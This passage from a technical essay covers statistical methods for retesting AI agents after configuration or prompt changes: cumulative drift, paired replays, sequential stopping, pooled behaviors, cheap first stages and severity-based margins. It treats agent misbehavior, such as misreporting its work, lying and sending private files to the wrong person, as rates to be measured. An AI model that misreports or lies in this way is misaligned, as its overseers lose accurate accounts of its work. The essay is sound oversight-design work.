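If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, no change looks like a problem. A test with 2,300 runs per configuration has only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the first increase. If the developer instead compares each version with the original tested configuration, the third change breaks the limit, and about 500 runs per configuration would reveal the whole rise from 1% to 3.6%. Comparing with the original is therefore safer and takes fewer runs, but it requires the developer to keep the original configuration, test cases and grader in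 working order.

Drug researchers call this problem "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software with a margin of five percentage points. Each update lost 2.5 points on one of two accuracy measures and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losing measure alternating from one update to the next. When each update was compared with the last approved version, the software reliably ended up worse on both measures. Policies that compared it with every earlier approved version prevented this.

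Feng and colleagues also found a weakness in using only the original version as the reference. When updates first improved the software and later made it worse, that policy allowed the gains to be lost. A developer whose change cuts an agent's misbehavior rate from 1% to 0.5% should therefore adopt 0.5% as the new reference, but should never raise the reference after a change that increases the rate.

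The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) applies the same principle to changes made without an approved plan. The manufacturer compares each modified version with the device the agency last cleared, and files a new submission when the cumulative effect of the changes crosses the threshold.

Prompt edits can accumulate in the same way. In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), small Qwen2.5 models worked on math problems while a second model repeatedly proposed edits to their system prompt. The agents kept any edit that raised the score on 40 problems, and they adopted 13 to 21 edits per run even when no real improvement was available. Between 72% and 100% of these edits didn't help on fresh problems, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 points. Product teams that tune a prompt against a small test set follow a similar rule.

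### Replaying the same cases

Testers can save runs by giving both configurations the same cases, since cases where both behave the same way cancel out. The number of cases needed is then proportional to d, the share of cases on which the two behave differently. With two independent samples, it is proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the misbehavior rate.

In Singh's data on 1,707 comparisons of compressed models, pairing cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 4.2 overall, and by 2.3 to 14.7 depending on the benchmark. For a two-point margin on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Singh calculates 2,164 questions instead of 7,727. These counts are too low for a test in both directions, because an unchanged model would pass only about 60% of the time, not 80%. Raising both counts by about 40% fixes this and keeps the ratio between them the same.

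Pairing saves the most cases when misbehavior depends mostly on the case. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of cases and 80% of those are the same cases in both configurations, d is 0.4% and the test needs a fifth as many cases as an unpaired one. If misbehavior occurs at random, d is about 2% and pairing saves nothing. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* attributes more than half of the variance in agents' scores to run-to-run noise, so developers shouldn't count on savings as large as Singh's. They can estimate d by running the old configuration twice on the same cases.

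### Stopping early

Completing a fixed number of runs is wasteful if the new configuration performs very badly in the first hundred. But testers can't simply check the results as they come in and stop when they like them. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), which tests whether updates stay within limits that their developers declared, simulated updates whose true rate was exactly at a limit of 2%. When the researchers recalculated a standard 5% test after every five samples, it wrongly approved 33% of the updates.

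Sequential tests allow this constant checking. In ZayxShawn's version, the tester starts with an imaginary $1 and bets half of the current sum on each case where the two configurations disagree. When the test is adapted to misbehavior, the sum grows by half whenever only the new configuration misbehaves and halves whenever only the old one does. If the new configuration is no worse, the chance that the sum ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. If only the new configuration misbehaves in each of the first eight disagreements, the sum passes $20 and the test can stop.

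If the rate has jumped from 1% to 10%, this test would stop after about 90 cases on average. If the rate has only doubled, the test would take about 2,500 cases, slightly more than the fixed test. Sequential tests therefore save many cases when the change is large and few or none when it is near the limit. Bhardwaj reports 78% fewer trials in three business scenarios, and ZayxShawn reports about 18% fewer evaluations than the rule of keeping any edit that raised the score.

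A developer who wants to approve a change needs the opposite test, which stops when the evidence shows that the rate is below the limit. *Where Did the Update Go?* found that such a test took a median of 1,070 samples to approve an update with a true rate of 1% when the limit was 2%. The method in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) runs both tests at once and gives one of three verdicts: better, worse, or the same within a tolerance.

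Zhou and colleagues are mainly concerned with the cost of human reviewers, who label a few of the answers that a model has already graded. They found that a standard method, which sends reviewers mostly the answers the grader is unsure about, needed more labels as the grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The method almost never checks answers the grader is confident about, so a single mistake found there would count heavily, and the test has to stay cautious in case one turns up. Graders of agent transcripts will be confident that nearly all of them are clean, so reviewers should still read a fair number of the transcripts that the grader is confident are clean.

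Testers can also shift runs toward the situations whose results are most uncertain. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that this cut generations by 43–44% on tests of agents but helped little on a set of harmful requests that models almost always handled the same way. It may also help little with rare misbehavior, which looks more like the second case.

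### Pooling related behaviors

Suppose testers grade each run for ten kinds of misreporting, each of which occurs in 0.1% of runs. Detecting a doubling in any one of them takes 23,500 runs per configuration. Together they occur in about 1% of runs, so if a change doubles all ten, 2,300 runs per configuration are enough to detect it.

If the change doubles only one of the ten, the combined rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, far too little to detect with that many runs. Pooling therefore assumes that a change moves related behaviors together. The logistic model of Järviniemi and colleagues makes a milder form of this assumption by giving each factor the same effect across all models and environments. This can hide an isolated effect as large as the Comet passage's. A developer who pools should also check each behavior separately for jumps of tenfold or more, which take far fewer runs to detect.

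### A cheap first stage

Most changes probably do little, so a developer can run a short test first and the full test only if the short one suggests that the rate has risen. Suppose the tested rate is 1%, and the developer runs the new configuration 500 times, then runs the full test if the misbehavior appears in 8 or more of those runs. If the rate hasn't changed, the full test follows about 13% of the time, and the average number of runs falls from 4,600 to about 1,100. If the rate has doubled, the short test fails to trigger the full test about 22% of the time, but this would almost never happen with a fivefold rise. For a behavior with a rate of 0.1%, the short test would need ten times as many runs to work as well.

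*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a method whose first stage needs no grading. The old and new models process the same traffic, and if their answers differ in less than, for example, 1% of cases, their error rates can't differ by more than one percentage point. Of the harmless updates in the tests, 56% passed this way. For the others, people labeled only the disagreements, which took a median of 327 labels instead of 2,906. The method can also keep the total risk of a wrong approval within 5% over an unlimited series of updates.

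The theory covers tasks such as classification, in which two answers are either the same or not, and Balachandran excludes open-ended text that a judge has to grade. Two runs of an agent almost never match word for word, even in the same configuration. Bhardwaj instead reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of features such as tool use and reasoning depth, and tests whether the fingerprints have shifted. In one experiment, this detected 86% of behavioral changes, while comparing pass rates detected none. Using it as a first stage for detecting misbehavior assumes that an agent that starts lying more also changes its other behavior in some visible way, which nobody has established.

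All these methods also assume that the situations stay the same between tests. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for controlling errors over a series of updates are valid only if the data come from a source that doesn't change. This assumption fails whenever an agent gains a tool, because its users then bring it new kinds of tasks.

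### How severity should set the margin

In drug trials, the margin depends partly on a judgment about harm. The FDA's guidance describes a trial of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Statistical analysis of earlier trials indicated that the existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points. The agency judged on clinical grounds that a new drug could lose no more than half of that benefit, so the trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than streptokinase's.

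A developer can likewise start from the number of extra incidents it would accept. Suppose the office assistant handles 100,000 tasks a month and misreports its work in 1% of them, or 1,000. If the developer would accept 300 more, the margin is a factor of 1.3, and showing that the rate is within that margin takes about 18,000 runs per configuration. Suppose the assistant also sends a private file to the wrong person once in 10,000 tasks, or ten times a month. If the developer would accept at most two more a month, the margin is 1.2, and the same formula gives 3.7 million runs per configuration.

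Severe behaviors are usually rare and call for tight margins, both of which increase the number of runs a retest needs. Even replaying real traffic may not work for the rarest behaviors, since OpenAI doesn't expect Deployment Simulation to measure rates below about one in 200,000 messages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates such rates by splitting a rare event into stages. If 1% of runs reach a first stage, 1% of those reach a second and 1% of those reach the event itself, the rate is one in a million, and testers can estimate each step from a few thousand runs. The method needs a measure that rises gradually toward the event. Runaway use of computing resources, which the paper studied, has such a measure, but sending a file to the wrong person has no obvious intermediate stage. The estimates also varied greatly with the mix of prompts, so a developer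 would have to use the same mix when comparing configurations.

Severity should determine the margin, so a developer who can't do enough runs to test for that margin shouldn't widen it. The result for the assistant's private files is therefore "inconclusive", and the developer should have a person approve those emails instead of relying on a measured rate.
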